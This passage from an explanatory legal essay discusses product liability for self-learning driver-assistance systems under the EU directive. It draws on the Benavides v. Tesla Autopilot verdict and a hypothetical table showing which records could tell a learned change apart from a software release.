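Matthias's argument has most legal force in the development risk defence. Under this defence, a manufacturer is not liable if no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible while the manufacturer controlled the product. The defence looks weak for a learned following gap, because engineers can test the whole permitted range. It might succeed for a network that keeps retraining itself, although researchers already know the main ways such networks go wrong. Countries may keep existing laws that exclude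 the defence, or introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product. People injured by the same kind of learned fault could therefore get different results in different countries.

Releasing a better software version does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective. If a company offers a safety update and the vehicle's owner negligently fails to install it, a court may reduce or refuse the owner's own compensation.

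### When the driver should have been watching

With driver assistance, the supervising driver can also be liable. The directive leaves national rules on driver fault in place. In the American case *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility between a driver who was not watching the road and the company that made his car.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, raising the speed to 62 mph, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's software detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. The car went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck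 two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The evidence against McGee was strong. He admitted that he had not been looking and that he had known he was responsible for responding to stop signs. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, after which he often parked briefly and switched Autopilot on again. But Tesla had recorded this misuse without significantly restricting his access. Its manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on this road. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court held that a jury could reasonably find the design defective for that reason. Stempel's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025) reports that the judge also wrote that McGee's admissions did not automatically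 make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee, who had already settled with the victims, 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). CBT News reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, so the verdict may be overturned. In November it was still arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The case was about the car's design and warnings, not a change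 after sale.

The jury's reasoning could easily extend to changes in a car's behaviour, though. McGee knew that his car would not stop for signs. A driver whose car stopped for them until an overnight release changed that would have a better excuse, especially if nobody had told her. The company's knowledge matters too. Tesla had records of McGee's strikeouts, and a developer whose cars report what they have learned would struggle to claim it could not have known about a dangerous gap.

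The two legal systems can divide the cost differently. Suppose a bystander loses €3 million, and the manufacturer is one third responsible and the driver two thirds. If each party pays only its own share, the manufacturer pays €1 million and the bystander must claim the rest from the driver. Under the EU directive, another person's fault does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes, so the bystander can claim the full €3 million from the manufacturer. National law may then let the manufacturer recover part of that money from the driver.

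Drivers who are hurt themselves are in a weaker position. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67 per cent of the fault would recover nothing. European courts may also reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault. Proving that the car changed may therefore be very important for a driver who did not know it had.

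### Records that tell a learned change from a release

An ordinary crash recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking around the time of a collision, might show that a car braked late but not why it was following so closely. To find out, investigators could replay the recorded sensor data through the software release on the car and the one before it. They would run each release twice, once with the factory values and once with the values the car had learned. The table shows a possible result.

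| | Factory values | Learned values |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 1.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Release at the time of the crash | 1.2 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The dangerous 0.7-second gap occurs only when the new release uses learned values, so neither the release nor the learning explains it alone. The car might have learned to shorten its gap by five steps, each of which was 0.02 seconds in the old release and 0.1 seconds in the new one. The developer is the natural party to hold responsible, because it could have tested the new release with values that its cars had already learned.

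For such a test, someone has to have kept the right records.

| Record | What a court could learn from it |
|---|---|
| A copy of each release, with the date the car installed it | Which software was driving, and what it does with factory values |
| Learned values, their permitted range and the time of each change | Whether the car had changed itself, and whether it stayed within its limits |
| The data that led to each learned change | Whether the car learned from its driver, from the road or from a faulty sensor |
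| Settings, resets and refused updates | What the driver had chosen |
| Active functions, warnings and driver inputs | Whether the driver had a fair chance to step in |
| Tests, approvals and notices to the driver | Who knew about the change, and who accepted it |

The record of which functions were active is easy to overlook. In *Benavides*, the car recorded, to the millisecond, an alert 66 seconds before the crash saying that cruise control would not brake. The two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic emergency braking.

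A few learned values take little space to store. Even the roughly 30,000 parameters that Fang and colleagues adapted would take up only about 120 kilobytes per copy, at four bytes each. The whole network has 132 million parameters and would take up about 530 megabytes, so a car that could retrain all of it would have to save copies much less often. The car should also send copies elsewhere. Access to the copies needs limits because they reveal how and possibly where someone drives.

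Under the EU directive, a court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible. If the company fails to do so, the court will presume that the product was defective. But the company only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, and it may have none if the learned gap was stored only in a car that burned out. The victim could then ask the court to presume a defect because the technology makes proof excessively difficult, but would still have to show that a defect was likely.

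According to the recitals, courts should also presume that a product is defective if it cannot log information that the law requires it to log. A legal duty to record learned values would therefore help victims even if a carmaker ignored the duty, because courts should then presume that the car was defective.
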